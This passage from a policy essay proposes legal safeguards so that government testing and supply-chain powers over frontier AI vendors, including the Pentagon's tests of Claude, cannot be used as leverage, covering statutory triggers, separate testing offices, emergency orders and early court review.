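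Buyers should be free to test what they buy, and the Pentagon's own tests of Claude gave it no power over anyone else's purchases. Testing becomes dangerous when the same office can use the results to restrict the company's other business. A separate office should make any finding that could lead to such a restriction, using a pass mark that it sets for every vendor before the tests start.

Completely separating safety testing from contract negotiation may be impractical. Few people know how to test these models well, and the best experts on a military risk may work for the military customer. Dividing a safety team as small as the one in the EU's AI Office would weaken both halves. The same testers could instead serve both the safety office and the contracting office, as long as contract negotiators cannot change safety findings or see them before publication.

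### Keeping oversight from becoming leverage

These cases suggest five features that any law giving the state power over frontier models should have. Each makes the state slower or less secretive, which is a drawback when a danger is urgent.

Legislators should write the triggers into the statute as precisely as SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. However, a legislature may take a year to change a definition that a new model can make obsolete in a week. As a compromise, the regulator could cover a new danger for 90 days while the legislature decides whether to extend the rule. The statute should also forbid the regulator from considering a company's terms with government customers unless those terms endanger the public.

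The law should keep testers separate from buyers, at least when an office's findings affect others. Separating them requires more staff and, for military models, giving more people classified information. A second office may also take weeks to repeat work the buyer has already done.

Companies should normally get notice and a chance to reply before a measure takes effect, for the reasons Judge Lin gave. But a month's warning would help a real saboteur, and some models may be too dangerous to leave online for that long. An emergency order could therefore start at once and expire after, say, 14 days unless officials had given their reasons and heard the company's answer by then.

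Both supply chain statutes already require officials to use the least intrusive means, but the D.C. Circuit accepted the convenience of a complete break with the vendor as satisfying this requirement under Section 4713. A stronger version would make officials explain in writing why ending the contract, or excluding the product only from certain systems, would not be enough. Writing the explanation would take time and might reveal how the military uses a model. Wei and Shu's interchangeable models would help, because a department that can replace a vendor quickly has less need to exclude that vendor from other companies' work. The department would have to pay for a second model and keep testing it, even if it was worse.

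Courts need to review a measure early when it reaches beyond the government's own purchases, because customers who leave during the litigation may never return. Judges could examine classified evidence in private and rule within days on whether an emergency order should continue. More people would see the classified evidence, and a judge with little technical knowledge might suspend an order that was needed. Officials could make a mistaken suspension less likely by presenting specific evidence of danger, which they should have before they tell a company's other customers to leave.
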